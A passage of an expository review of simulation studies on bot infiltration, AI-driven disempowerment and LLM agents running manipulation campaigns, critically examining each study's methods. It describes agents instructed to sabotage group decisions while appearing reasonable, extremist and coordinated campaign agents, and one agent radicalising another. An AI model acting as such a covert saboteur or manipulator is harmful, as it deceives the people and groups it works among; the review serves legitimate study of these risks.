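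Below 1% infiltration, bots that targeted influential people did slightly more harm than bots that found followers at random, mainly when most activity was resharing. Above 1%, targeting did less harm because the feeds of popular accounts filled up with junk and could hold no more, while many accounts with few followers stayed relatively clean.

In both models, therefore, the attacker gains more from broad reach than from clever targeting or more appealing content. A weakness of both is that the researcher gives the attacker that reach. Real operators have to earn or buy followers, and may need appealing content to do so.

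Lou and colleagues compared their model with data from real platforms, which the Reputation Game papers do not do. On Facebook, true and false news stories had almost the same distribution of popularity. Members of the team had argued in an earlier paper that limited attention and information overload could explain this without any bots, but they found an error in their analysis and retracted the paper. (Kainz and colleagues cite what appears to be that retracted paper to support their own account of limited attention.) In the corrected model, good items always do better than bad ones unless bots are present. With a little bot infiltration, the two distributions match.

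This shows that bots could produce the pattern, but it is weak evidence that they did. With higher infiltration or deception, the model makes bad items more popular than good ones, which matches a different study of Twitter, so the model can fit either result. The model also reproduces a second finding from Twitter, that human sharing of articles from unreliable sources grew faster than bot sharing, but it does so in a simulation where humans follow half of all the bots. The match on popularity needed low infiltration, so the two matches come from different model settings.

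The model grew into SimSoM, a simulator in which attackers can also flood the network with posts. According to *If It Looks Like a User* (2026), later agent-based models have added spread between platforms, imitations of particular online communities and posts written by language models. According to the same paper, such simulators usually rely on stylised parameters, and researchers rarely check them against the results of real interventions.

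Even a well-calibrated version of the 2019 model could miss a shift in attention away from the dam, because the model counts any appealing post by a human as high quality. If residents of the town below the dam took up the parking quarrel and wrote lively posts about it, measured quality would stay high while posts about the dam disappeared from their feeds.

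## How do simulations represent collective resistance?

A simulated majority tends to lose if it cannot adapt and to win if it can detect manipulation with certainty and without effort, so a simulation with either rule hardly tests resistance. A simulation properly tests resistance only if the agents themselves choose whether to resist, have to give something up to do so, and can fail.

The effort that resistance requires matters because people may free-ride, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. Suppose repairing the dam is worth $500 to each of the town's 1,000 residents. Tracing the fake accounts and warning the neighbours would take one resident an evening, which she values at $20, and would raise the chance of reaching 600 signatures by one percentage point. Her expected gain is only $5, so she stays at home, although the town's expected gain would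 be $5,000. A simulation in which warnings take no effort leaves this problem out. The gossip game also left it out, because agents could diversify their topics without any penalty.

### Learning to be unpredictable

In *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems*, Brinkmann, Cebrian and Pescetelli (2023) set 40 learning agents against an algorithm that tries to predict what each agent will do. The researchers had in mind leaderless protests, where people coordinate while the authorities use AI to anticipate their actions.

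The agents are connected in a random network, and in each round every agent picks one of four colours. An agent earns a point if its colour differs from those of all its neighbours, which Brinkmann and colleagues compare to protesters spreading out so that no event has too many or too few people. The predictor earns a point for every colour it guesses correctly, and each side loses a point when the other gains one. If an agent always plays red, its neighbours can easily avoid matching it, but the predictor can also easily guess its colour. Picking at random makes the agent harder to predict, but it will often match a neighbour.

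Both sides learn by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Agents see only their own colour and their neighbours' colours. The predictor comes in three designs:

- *Personal:* each agent faces its own separate model, which learns from that agent alone.
- *Shared:* a single model learns from everyone, and copies of it predict each agent from local information. Most commercial AI works like this.
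- *Global:* a single model sees all 40 agents' colours and predicts them all at once.

The table gives averages for the last 1,000 episodes of 20 rounds each. For comparison, it includes a predictor that guesses at random. The last column measures how varied an agent's colour sequences are.

| Predictor | Colours predicted correctly | Agents coordinating | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 25% | 85% | 2.1 |
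| Personal | 40% | 58% | 3.6 |
| Shared | 24% | 65% | 4.3 |
| Global | 46% | 69% | 2.7 |

The shared predictor started out about as accurate as the others but ended at chance level. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that it mostly picks up habits common across the population, such as keeping one colour for a whole episode, and that the agents gave those habits up. The personal and global predictors could adapt to particular agents, which made these predictors harder to escape. The researchers infer that highly personalised algorithms may be more dangerous tools of oppression than general-purpose ones.

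A rough score for the collective is the share of agents that coordinated minus the share that were predicted. This score is 60 points against random guesses, 41 against the shared predictor, 23 against the global one and 18 against the personal ones. Even the shared predictor lowered the score considerably, because avoiding it made coordination harder.

Facing a shared predictor also made the agents behave alike. A measure of how much colour sequences differed between agents fell from 15.4 to 4.1, but stayed fairly stable under the other designs. Brinkmann and colleagues interpret this as a shared behavioural code that lets agents coordinate without becoming predictable. Part of the effect has a simpler explanation, because agents that use every sequence about equally often will look alike on this measure whether or not they share a code. The agents were not just choosing at random, since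 random choices would have let only 42% of them coordinate, but each could have had its own way of responding to its neighbours.

### From learning agents to citizens

The paper's abstract claims evidence that "decentrally organized humans can overcome" the totalitarian danger of AI. The results don't support this even for the simulated agents, which coordinated much less against every learning predictor than against random guesses. The discussion more carefully states that the findings are not evidence of real-world effects, good or bad.

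Citizens also learn under very different conditions from the agents, which practised for thousands of episodes and received rewards throughout. A protest movement gets only a few attempts, and police who correctly predict a march can arrest the people who would have learned from it, whereas an agent whose colour the predictor guesses loses a point and keeps playing. When Brinkmann and colleagues raised the learning rate, the differences in predictability between the designs disappeared, so the apparent advantage of facing a shared predictor may hold only for agents that adapt at a moderate pace.

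The task represents some kinds of resistance better than others. Being unpredictable may help people who organise unannounced protests, but not the residents below the dam, who need 600 people to do the same thing in public and whose opponents already know what it is. The agents also never have to sacrifice anything for one another, since each earns its own point by choosing a colour.

### Will future victims help current ones?

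*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models people losing their livelihoods and bargaining power to AI, rather than AI manipulation. The current victims include artists and writers whose work AI is already replacing. Future victims still have their jobs, and the model centres on whether they sacrifice something to support the current victims or wait and see.

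The model treats the conflict as a series of battles. The resisting movement has m parts, and its opponent is s times as strong in total and has n parts. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and each battle pits one part against another. The movement wins a battle with probability

p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

It prevails once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and fails once it has lost m more than it has won. Its overall chance of prevailing is

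q(m) = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

unless sm = n, in which case it is m/(m + n).

Suppose the opponent is four times as strong but has ten parts. A united movement (m = 1) then wins 71% of its battles and prevails 60% of the time. If it splits in two, those figures fall to 56% and 39%.

Uniting costs each member c straight away. Victory brings each member a benefit b in every later period, and members discount the future at a rate r, so victory is worth b/(e^r − 1) to them today. A member is willing to unite if

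(q(1) − q(2)) · b/(e^r − 1) ≥ c

With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Discount rate | Value of victory today | Expected payoff if divided | Expected payoff if united | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (patient) | 19.0 | 7.4 | 10.4 | Unite |
| 1 (short-sighted) | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | Wait and see |

The break-even discount rate is about 0.36. Unity also becomes less likely if members underestimate what they stand to lose, which lowers their estimate of b. People who expect to gain from the opponent's victory refuse to unite even if it requires no sacrifice.

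Members must also believe that uniting will make a difference. With r = 0.1, they unite only if they think the opponent is between about 3 and 11 times as strong as their own movement. Above that range, they expect to lose either way, which Park and Tegmark call defeatism. Below it, they are complacent. In this example, members who think the opponent is less than about 2.5 times as strong will think that unity does harm, because a movement in two parts can recover from losing the first battle and a united one cannot. Park and Tegmark's proof that complete unity is best applies only to a sufficiently strong opponent.

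The researchers find what they call preliminary corroboration in history, from Napoleon's first Italian campaign to the plastics industry's promotion of recycling. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because they were chosen as examples of divide-and-conquer. A test would also have to look for movements that won while divided or lost while united.

### Free-riding and the cost of solidarity

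Free-riding can't occur in Park and Tegmark's model, because greater unity requires everyone's consent. A member who refuses to contribute stops the whole coalition from becoming more united, so she can't let the others contribute and then share the victory.

The conclusion changes if the coalition can go ahead without her. Suppose the movement has ten patient members, and each one who joins adds a tenth of the total improvement in the chance of winning. A member who joins then gains an expected 0.41 but gives up 1. All ten stay out and expect 7.4 each, although they would expect 10.4 each if they all joined. Patience and belief in success are enough for solidarity only because of the veto. Unlike the residents of a town, a union that can bind its members to a strike has a similar mechanism.

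Even with the veto, the condition shows only that unity can last once everyone has agreed to it. If at least two members refuse, no one else's vote matters, so general refusal is also stable.

Free-riding is not the only possible reason for staying out. In Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, a bystander who knew that she was the next target would always help the first victim. She stays out because she can't tell whether the attacker has wider aims. Conquest would cost her ℓ. Joining the fight costs d and still leaves a chance p₂ of conquest, so she stays out if the probability that she is next is no higher than

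κ = (p₂·ℓ + d) / ℓ

If ℓ = 10, d = 2 and p₂ = 0.3, then κ = 0.5.

Raising the attacker's cost of attacking can make division easier, because the bystander infers that the attacker had a special reason to attack this particular victim. In one version of the model, the attacker's gains from the two victims are independent draws between 0 and 1, and everyone knows which victim is worth more. If people expect the first victim to surrender, the probability that the bystander is next is (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the cost of an attack. The bystander joins the resistance when c = 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.67, but when c = 0.5 the probability falls to 0.33 and staying out becomes a stable outcome, although joint resistance remains possible.

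This may be the more relevant obstacle for covert manipulation. The members of Park and Tegmark's movement know who their opponent is, even if they misjudge its strength, but the residents below the dam see a quarrel about parking and can't tell from it that someone is trying to stop the repair.

### Who pays to find out?

If the threat is unclear, someone has to investigate it, and others can free-ride on that work too. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models a situation much like the petition. Members of a group must together contribute enough to avert a loss, but they don't know how much is enough unless they pay a fixed price to find out. The paper shows that the information is never worth more to an individual than the cost of contributing. So if signing takes a resident ten minutes, she has no selfish reason to spend an evening checking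 whether her signature is needed.

Sharing information makes a large difference. When people who paid for it pass it on, groups succeed at lower levels of risk, even though fewer individuals pay. Errors in passing it on do not reduce success, but false information does, especially when it starts with well-connected people. This suggests that a group can resist manipulation without everyone investigating, as long as the few who do can reach the others and manipulators can't easily imitate them.

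*The evolution of deception* reaches a compatible conclusion, recommending that individuals investigate publicly shared knowledge themselves and punish those who deceive or fail to contribute, rather than rely on central regulation of public knowledge. In its simulated societies, deception destabilised cooperation, which returned when agents could do both. As in the costly-information model, the agents had a way to establish the truth, which real readers often lack.

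Language-model agents may not respond to incentives as people do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, in which players can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites that result and an apparently opposite one, that models' contributions can stay the same even when the fund returns nothing. Such agents might look selfish or public-spirited because of their training rather than their situation. Researchers can check for this by changing how much agents lose by helping and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

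### Two campaigns and a passive public

In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025), one specialist does all the resisting, a language model called the Blue Agent. It debunks misinformation, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, spread by another language model called the Red Agent. The two compete to persuade 50 other agents, which have numerical opinions and no strategy of their own. At the start, 20 side with Blue, 10 with Red and 20 with neither.

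A third language model rates each message's potency based on its clarity, evidence, relevance and impact. Blue starts with 100 units of resources and uses them up faster when it sends more potent messages. Red has no resource limit, but its more potent messages incur a penalty because informed people tend to reject them. After each round, the simulation tells both agents how many followers they have gained or lost.

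A member of the public responds to a neighbour only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold μ. After 100 rounds, the two sides had the following shares.

| Threshold μ | Blue (started at 40%) | Red (started at 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% |

Red gained more ground than Blue at every threshold. When Blue spent heavily in the first 20 rounds, with μ at 0.9, its share peaked at 52%, an extra gain of only two percentage points. Qasmi and colleagues conclude that early spending produces quick gains but risks weakening Blue's long-term influence. They stopped these runs after 50 rounds because resources ran down quickly, so the long-term loss is more a reasonable inference than a result.

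The rule for updating opinions raises a more serious doubt. As the paper prints it, a person with opinion O_m who hears a neighbour with opinion O_n moves to

O_m + μ·(O_m − O_n)

With μ = 0.7, someone at 0.4 who hears a neighbour at 0.2 moves to 0.54, further away from the neighbour. Models of this type normally move people closer together, which here would mean 0.26. If the program follows the printed rule, people who listen to each other move further apart, and the paper's finding that higher thresholds increase polarisation follows from the rule itself. If the sign in the rule is a misprint, the finding may stand. Checking the program against its description would show which rule it uses.

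The amount Blue was charged for each message was also unreliable, because it partly reflected noise in the ratings. Two judges rated each message, and their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 on a scale where values near 1 mean strong agreement.

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, gave both campaigns equal budgets and replaced the numerical public with 30 language-model agents, who read messages and rewrote their opinions. Each campaign could send 250 messages, early, late or evenly over 25 rounds. The campaign arguing that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions gained 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 when it spent early and its opponent spent late, but only 0.03 when both spent late. It did best by avoiding its opponent's schedule, while the opponent generally did best by matching it, so under every pair of schedules at least one side could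 have done better by switching. This result rests mostly on eight runs per pair and was absent in about a fifth of the statistical resamples. With a numerical public, both sides did best by spending late. Advice on when to spend a debunking budget therefore depends on the attacker's schedule and on how the researcher models the public.

### Stress-testing an institution

A majority can also resist through its institutions, without anyone deliberately fighting a manipulator. *System Level Safety Evaluations*, by the research group Equilibria Network (2025), proposes testing whether whole defensive processes survive coordinated attack. It defines a process as a mechanism that steers towards a good result regardless of who fills the roles, such as peer review or democratic deliberation. The tests would measure how well AI agents can coordinate an attack and how well the institution withstands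 it.

In a preliminary experiment, ten language-model agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds. The share of saboteurs, who were instructed to shrink the resources while appearing reasonable, ranged from 0% to 90%. The group decided by direct vote, through elected representatives or by liquid democracy, in which agents can delegate their votes to others based on performance. A prediction market gave all agents imperfect hints about which investments would do well.

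The institutions broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high. However, the saboteurs drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions, so the result can't show how robust the institutions are. Six determined saboteurs out of ten could decide every direct vote, so if a group with that many survived, they most likely weren't really sabotaging it. Equilibria Network acknowledges the problem and presents the experiment as a demonstration of the method.

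Nasim and Fay had a similar problem. They told a campaign agent to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but when they classified every message by the side it took, 97% argued the opposite. Here, counting how often each saboteur backed the harmful investment would help show whether the institution survived actual sabotage.

Equilibria Network suggests several further tests. In one, attackers fabricate claims and supporting evidence while other agents check them, and researchers measure how many false claims gain wide acceptance. In another, attackers publish fake research papers that cite one another. In a third, deceivers build reputations and vouch for each other. This test most resembles the 50 accounts in the town.

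### What counts as resistance

The four main models give resistance different meanings, and each leaves out something that the town would need.

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Park and Tegmark | Qasmi and colleagues | Equilibria Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What resistance means | Coordinating while staying hard to predict | Agreeing unanimously to unite | A specialist's counter-campaign | An institution that keeps making good decisions |
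| Cost | Points lost to the predictor, and harder coordination | A fixed cost for each member | Blue's resources; the public pays nothing | Shared resources lost through bad decisions |
| Free-riding | Little scope, as agents earn their own points | The veto prevents it | Impossible, as the public makes no choices | Not tested |
| Detection | Unnecessary; agents learn from rewards | The opponent is known, but members may misjudge its strength | Blue knows from the start which side spreads misinformation | Saboteurs hide; poor results may expose them |
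| Communication | Agents see their neighbours' colours | Members vote | Both campaigns send messages; neighbours affect each other's opinions | Votes, delegation and market prices |

None of these simulations includes an ordinary member of the majority who can discover a manipulation, decide whether a warning is worth the effort, and then be ignored. A simulation of the town could include all of this. Each day, residents would choose whether to spend some of their limited time checking an account or posting a warning. Checks would sometimes be wrong, and the 50 accounts could post false warnings about real residents. Researchers could then increase the time each check takes until residents stopped checking, and record how many signatures the petition had by day 30.

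## What do simulations with language-model agents add?

In a numerical model, a warning about the dam is a number, and the numbers representing agents' opinions move towards it. A language-model agent receives the text of the warning, so a vague rumour and a copy of the engineer's report can affect it differently. The drawback is that nobody has written down the rule by which a message changes the agent's opinion.

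### One round, step by step

Suppose the simulated town has a resident called Ruth. Each round, the program assembles a prompt for the language model that plays her, in four parts:

1. *Persona.* Ruth is 61, runs a bakery, trusts engineers and dislikes the council.
2. *Memory.* This is a record of what she read and wrote in earlier rounds, often condensed into a summary or diary.
3. *Feed.* The program picks ten forum posts, some from accounts she follows.
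4. *Task.* She may post, reply, share, follow someone or do nothing.

The model returns an action and, if necessary, the text of a post. The program puts the post on the forum, where other residents may see it, and updates Ruth's memory. It then gives the model a survey question, such as how safe the dam is on a scale from 1 to 7, and the model answers as Ruth.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, express the central step as

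response ~ P(response | persona + memory + task + messages received)

which means that the program draws a response at random from the probabilities the model assigns, given that text. Ruth has no stored opinion between rounds. Her opinion is whatever the model answers when the program asks.

The way researchers measure agents' opinions can therefore affect the results. Agents in the study by Chen and colleagues write a diary entry about their latest survey ratings, and the diary goes into the next prompt, so one answer can influence the next. Other researchers delete the survey from the agent's memory, which they could not do with a person. Researchers can also infer opinions from posts, but an agent that starts writing vaguely will then look undecided.

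### What the words add, and what they hide

The main advantage of language-model agents is that researchers can vary an argument while keeping its conclusion fixed. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 80 AI agents argued against abortion in two styles. Compassionate messages moved more agents overall, but moral condemnation had a disproportionate effect on those with strong prior commitments. In a model where each message is only a position on a scale, the two campaigns would be identical.

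The attention game had an explicit rule, so a line of algebra gave the size of minority at which attention collapses. The rule that language-model agents follow is hidden, so researchers have to run the simulation to find such a threshold. Even then, if Ruth changes her mind, they may not know whether she was persuaded by a good argument, followed the majority, or reflected the model's tendency to agree with whatever it has just read. Researchers can sometimes recover part of the hidden rule through experiments, as De Marzo and colleagues did for conformity.

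IO Factory is a compromise because it uses a formula to calculate attitude change, which lets Olejnik and colleagues trace why the campaign against public institutions had a larger effect than the one promoting trust in Russia. The program processed only about a fifth more exposures in the institutions campaign, but 90.4% of them changed a civilian's attitude, compared with 33.5% in the Russia campaign.

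### A mayoral election on Mastodon

*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulator of this kind. It connected Concordia, a software library for simulating the daily lives of language-model agents, to a working server of the social network Mastodon. The agents lived in the fictitious town of Storhampton, which was about to elect a mayor. The candidates were Bill, who promised tax breaks and jobs, and Bradley, who promised environmental regulation and larger social programmes. The simulation covered 24 hours and polled each agent on its voting intention every half-hour.

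The team compared three set-ups, each with 20 agents and again with 100:

- In the control, Bradley led at first, but his lead disappeared during the day.
- In the second set-up, every voter's background included the belief that they "don't care about the environment, only about having a stable job". Bill led from the start.
- In the third, one voter, Glenn, had the goal of winning votes for Bill through disinformation and other underhand tactics. Among 20 agents, Bradley's lead had almost gone after five half-hour steps. Among 100, the election went much as it had in the control.

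Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that the number of malicious agents must grow with the population to have the same effect. That is plausible, but they ran each set-up only once at each size, so the difference could be chance. Bradley lost his lead even without Glenn, so Glenn can at most have sped up the loss.

The simulator's lasting contribution was practical. Simulating a day with 20 agents took under two and a half hours and cost $10, and repeated surveys let the team track changes in opinion. Later studies are much larger. IO Factory's biggest run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign operators, although Olejnik and colleagues used it only to show that the program could handle that many agents.

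### Is collective belief programmable?

He et al. argue that AI agents make it possible to deliberately steer a population's beliefs, which they call "programmable collective belief control". In their main experiment, 200 human-like agents and 80 AI agents interact for 50 rounds. A language model plays each human-like agent from a profile based on a real Reddit user, including the user's initial position and how much it had varied. The AI agents always argue against the position that was dominant at the start.

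Other language models classify every post as for, against or unclear. Their accuracy ranged from 81% to 96% on posts that people had already labelled. The table shows the share of human-like agents that ended up on the AI agents' side.

| Topic | AI agents' position | Without AI agents | With AI agents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
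| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

He and colleagues summarise the effects as 12.5% to 33.2%. That range leaves out feminism, where the campaign mostly moved supporters into the unclear category, and only by about four points.

They attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. But their own figures suggest the opposite. Without AI agents, 89.4% of the population ended up supporting capitalism and 79.5% supporting feminism, so the larger majority was easier to move. The language model may write or accept arguments against capitalism more readily than arguments against feminism, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a property of the topic.

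"Programmable" is therefore too strong a word. The same campaign had an effect of 33 points on one topic and almost none on another, so the campaign is an unreliable tool for an operator who can't predict which will happen. He and colleagues recognise this when they discuss how much effects depend on context.

The AI agents also made up 29% of the population (80 of 280). At that ratio, the town of 1,000 residents would face 400 fake accounts instead of 50. In a separate test on abortion, 5 or 20 AI agents among 200 human-like ones made no detectable difference. The town's 50 accounts would correspond to 10 AI agents in that test, which suggests that they wouldn't change many minds, although they might still distract people.

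However, the number of agents is a poor measure of a campaign's size. When He and colleagues put a single AI agent among 50 human-like agents and let everyone see its posts, opposition to abortion rose from 10.4% to 42.9%. At half that visibility, it reached 23.4%. Reach also made a large difference in Lou and colleagues' model of competing posts, and in both studies the researchers set the reach themselves.

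Some of the effect outlasted the campaign. When the 80 agents left after 10 rounds, opposition to abortion ended up only 1 point higher than without them, compared with 5.5 points higher when they left after 30. He and colleagues describe the 30-round result as statistically equivalent to that of a campaign that never stopped, but the full campaign in their main experiment added 12.5 points.

### Ten agents organise a campaign

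He and colleagues programmed their agents' strategy. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would coordinate without a human directing them. They simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

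The researchers tested three conditions, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign agents knew their goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, their prompt named the teammates. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds, where each agent proposed three tactics and a separate agent combined the proposals into a ranked list of five for all of them to follow.

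| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links within the campaign group | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

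Just knowing who their teammates were gave the agents most of the coordination they achieved with discussion. In the discussions, they came up with tactics seen in real campaigns, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and agreeing on key phrases. Nobody had to script these tactics, which is an advantage over using committed agents that repeat one word.

However, the agents coordinated heavily even before they knew who their teammates were. 82% of their re-shares went to teammates, compared with the 18% expected if they had spread them evenly over the other 49 accounts. The hashtag probably explains much of this. At the start only campaign agents knew it, so any early post that contained it came from a teammate.

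Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who their teammates are is enough to produce strong coordination, without explicit guidelines. But according to their appendix, the prompt for the second condition added "explicit instructions for coordination" as well as names. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to work with them.

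The evidence of influence on ordinary users is also limited. Users who shared the campaign's politics adopted the hashtag quickly, over 80% of them after seeing no more than ten campaign posts, while its opponents took longer. But the team measured hashtag use rather than belief, and notes that users can adopt a hashtag without endorsing it. Comments per campaign post stayed at about 0.33 in all three conditions, and the audience became no more diverse. Some p-values are below 0.001, but those tests compare individual comments or pairs of posts and agents, which influence one another within a run. With only three runs per condition, small differences such as 0.89 against 0.91 deserve little weight.

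### One agent radicalises another

The smallest simulated population has two agents. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one agent try to make another's beliefs more extreme. They created 3,309 target personas, each based on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, played both agents.

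The influencer first found a belief that mattered to the target, such as the belief that spending time outdoors improves well-being. The target also chose an unimportant belief from a list that included the claim that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The influencer then spent a 30-turn conversation pushing one of the two beliefs. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

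Every five turns, the target rated how important the belief was, how warmly it felt towards people who agreed or disagreed, and how much money and time it would give. It also rated its support for violent protest and its willingness to go to war over the belief. All six measures rose relative to the control, though the rise in support for violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns when the belief was unimportant. Pushing an important belief had a larger effect than pushing an unimportant one.

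To compare the two, Seckin and colleagues calculated

Δ = (important belief, pushed − control) − (unimportant belief, pushed − control)

Δ was positive from the start of the conversation, which the paper attributes to the target's existing preference for the important belief. But the target has that preference in the control too, so subtracting the control should remove its effect. Some of the early gap may therefore have another cause. The gap widened as the conversations continued, which better supports the paper's conclusion.

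It seems unlikely that a short chat would make anyone more willing to go to war over mountains and beaches. A simpler explanation is that the model carries the heated tone of the conversation into its questionnaire answers. Seckin and colleagues checked whether scores rose for all beliefs by asking about others. Scores rose for a related belief but stayed low for the unimportant one. This rules out a uniform rise, but a heated conversation about the outdoors could also affect answers about fresh air without changing any deeper system of beliefs.

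Seckin and colleagues state that the study concerns the vulnerability of AI agents, not of people. It is most relevant to assistants that act for a user, because an agent that becomes more willing to donate to a cause could give away the user's money.

### Artefacts of prompting and role-play

Several features of these results may come from the method rather than from the social process under study.

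Seckin and colleagues got different radicalisation results when they reworded the question about going to war. The targets' explanations suggest the new wording triggered the model's safety training. Some targets broke character and said they were neutral AIs without feelings, time or money. Removing these answers did not qualitatively change the main results.

A misunderstanding had a clearer effect. A few agents confused a belief's supporters with its opponents. As a result, criticising the opponents seemed to produce surprisingly little hostility between the two camps compared with other tactics. Without those conversations, the tactic performed much like the others. Researchers who look only at the scores would miss such errors, so they need to read some of the conversations.

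Simulated voters' opinions can drift without a manipulation campaign. Bradley's early lead in Storhampton may reflect the left-leaning bias that other studies have found in language models, as Puelma Touzel and colleagues note. Conversation then moved the voters away from Bradley, although no agent in the control was instructed to manipulate anyone. Opinion drifted similarly in He and colleagues' runs without AI agents. Opposition to Brexit was the dominant position at the start, but by round 50 only 11% of the human-like agents opposed it and 81% had no clear position.

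Such drift makes it essential to compare the results with a run without the manipulators. Chen and colleagues placed 1, 5 or 10 extremists among 104 agents during a simulated financial crisis. The extremists' prompts told them to urge everyone to withdraw their savings and sell their assets, and never to change their views. The average ordinary agent moved towards their position by 2.79, 2.80 and 2.76 points respectively on a scale from 1 to 7, so one extremist apparently had as much effect as ten.

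However, the baseline for these figures is a survey taken before the agents interacted. The experiment has no run in which 104 ordinary agents discuss the crisis among themselves. Five rounds of talk about failing banks might frighten the agents even without an extremist, which would explain why the number of extremists made no difference.

The team's election scenario raises the same suspicion. Five extremists with about six neighbours each can directly reach only about 30 of the 99 other agents. Even if all 30 had adopted the most extreme position, the average shift would have been about 1.2 points. With three of the four models, it was about 2.8 after one round. Either messages travelled across several links within the round, or something other than the extremists moved the agents.

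Chen and colleagues did include a proper comparison in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other. With GPT-5.5, cooperation fell from 95.4% without extremists to 83.0% with them. About five of those twelve points came from the extremists' own refusals to cooperate, and the rest came from a change in how the other agents behaved.

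Simulated agents can be too alike. In the first condition of Orlando and colleagues' experiment, campaign agents that didn't know their teammates wrote posts with a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for ordinary users. Both groups used Llama 3.3 70B, so the campaign agents' shared instructions probably explain more of the difference than the shared model does. In the third condition, where the agents held discussions, similarity was 0.91. A researcher who saw only that result might credit it to the discussions, although they added just 0.02. Similar posts could also make detectors that look for similarity seem more effective than they would be against a varied swarm.

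**Obedience to the role.** Agents can follow their instructions too closely. Chen and colleagues told their extremists not to change position, so their stubbornness is part of the set-up rather than a finding. One ordinary agent in the prisoner's dilemma explained its first move by its "moderate tendency to help others", which sounds like a personality profile. Such behaviour shows that the model can act on a description, but reveals little about how helpful people respond to betrayal.

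Agents can also follow their roles too loosely. He and colleagues measured how well human-like agents adopted the initial position in their profile, using a score where 1 is perfect. The agents scored 0.68 with the profile and 0.39 without it, so even with it, many posts expressed the wrong position. In Nasim and Fay's vaccine campaign, the agent mostly argued against its assigned claim, probably because of the model's safety training.

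**Recognition.** A model's training data may describe the experiment it is taking part in. Chen and colleagues based their financial scenario on the subprime mortgage crisis, and any current model has been trained on accounts of how that ended. An agent that predicts collapse may be reproducing what happened in 2008 rather than responding to its neighbours. Their prisoner's dilemma uses the standard payoffs from decades of published research, and one extremist justified its choice as "strictly dominant", a term from game theory textbooks. This shows familiarity with the theory but doesn't show that recognition changed the result. Researchers could measure the effect by inventing a new story and unfamiliar payoffs with the same incentives, then checking whether the agents behave differently.

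Chen and colleagues ran their election scenario with four models and kept everything else the same. After one round, ordinary agents had moved towards the extremists by about 2.8 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, and by 2.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents using the first three models barely moved in the second round, and the program stopped those runs. The Claude agents moved most of the way back, and by round five their shift was only 0.7 points. A one-round study would have found similar results for all four models and missed the Claude agents' recovery.

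Results differed between Llama 2 and Llama 3 in Ashery and colleagues' naming game, which suggests that changing a model's version may matter as much as changing its supplier. Seckin and colleagues repeated their main comparison with two additional openly available models and found the same pattern, which makes their result more credible than one from a single model. Orlando and colleagues used only one model, so their finding about coordination may not hold for the models that a campaign would use today.

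## How much do results move when the parameters change?

When distracted people return on their own, attention in the attention game settles at x* = r/(r + d). The earlier result of 0.60 assumed a return rate r of 0.3 and a minority reach c of 4, and nobody measured either number. If the minority is 5% of the population, so that d = 0.05·c, and we know only that r lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and c between 2 and 8, attention could settle anywhere from 0.20 (r = 0.1, c = 8) to 0.83 (r = 0.5, c = 2). If the majority needs more than half its members to stay attentive, it wins whenever r is larger than d, which is true in 62.5% of the range, so who wins depends on the two unmeasured numbers.

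Sensitivity analysis measures how much an outcome changes when parameters change. Its methods differ in how many parameters they vary at once and how many runs they need.

### One parameter at a time

The simplest method is to change one parameter and hold the others at a baseline. From a baseline of r = 0.3 and c = 4, attention ranges from 0.33 to 0.71 when only r changes, and from 0.43 to 0.75 when only c changes. Neither range includes the extremes of 0.20 and 0.83, which occur only when both parameters change.

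Varying one parameter at a time requires only 41 settings for ten parameters with five values each, counting the shared baseline once. As *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out, plotting the outcome against each parameter also shows the shape of its influence, including any sudden thresholds.

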